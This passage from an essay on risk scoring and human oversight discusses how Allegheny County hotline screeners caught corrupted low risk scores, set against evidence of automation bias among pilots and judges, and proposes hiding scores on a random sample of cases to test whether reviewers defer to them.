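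The square-root rule also does not protect against a bad score. Press assumes accurate risk estimates and shows that strong profiling is inefficient even then. If a score wrongly puts someone's risk at zero, the rule gives that person no checks. The case for reviewing low-scored cases in a single pass must therefore rest on the three premises above.

### People who see every case, with the score as advice

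Allegheny County's child-maltreatment hotline gets few enough calls that a person can consider each one. In August 2016, the county began showing its call screeners a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the system marked the call for investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

A software fault then corrupted some of the data behind the scores, often by replacing real values with zeros, so screeners sometimes saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what each score should have been and compared it with what the screeners did. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the county introduced the tool, excluding calls the county was legally required to investigate.

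The screeners paid attention to the score. They investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after its introduction, but for calls that belonged in the marked group, the rate rose from 58 to 71 percent. They also noticed many of its errors. When the system displayed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of calls whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the others. They investigated calls that belonged in the marked group at about the same rate regardless of the displayed score.

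The investigations suggest that the screeners were right to distrust those low scores. Social workers opened a case in more than half of the investigated calls whose score of 11 to 15 was too low, and in 15 percent of the other investigated calls in that range. If the county had sent screeners only the calls that scored 16 or higher, nobody would have considered any of these calls.

Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 57 percent of the calls the system had marked by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all marked calls.

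These results come from an accident, so the researchers could not vary the conditions to see what made the screeners so successful. Most of the errors were small. The screeners had heard the call, could look up the records that the software had misread, and had mostly learned the job before the score existed, so they were well placed to catch a calculation error. The study doesn't show that they could catch a score that was calculated correctly but was wrong because the family's records looked harmless. It also doesn't show what happened to children whose calls they dismissed.

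Other research finds that people rely too much on automated advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues review studies in which pilots overlooked problems that their cockpit systems had not flagged, which is the same kind of error as trusting a low score. Complex tasks and time pressure make this error more common. In Maryland, judges tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. The hospital's doctors also corrected little of the bias in its score.

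Much of the difference arises because the hotline's screeners had information that the score did not use and time to consider it. A reviewer who has 18 seconds per case, and who may see only the data behind the score, will probably skim the low-scored cases and pass them. The score will then in effect decide which cases get real scrutiny, even though a person has looked at all of them. An organisation can test for this by hiding the score on a random sample of cases. If reviewers flag many more of the low-scored cases when they can't see the score, then seeing it leads them to pass cases they would otherwise flag.
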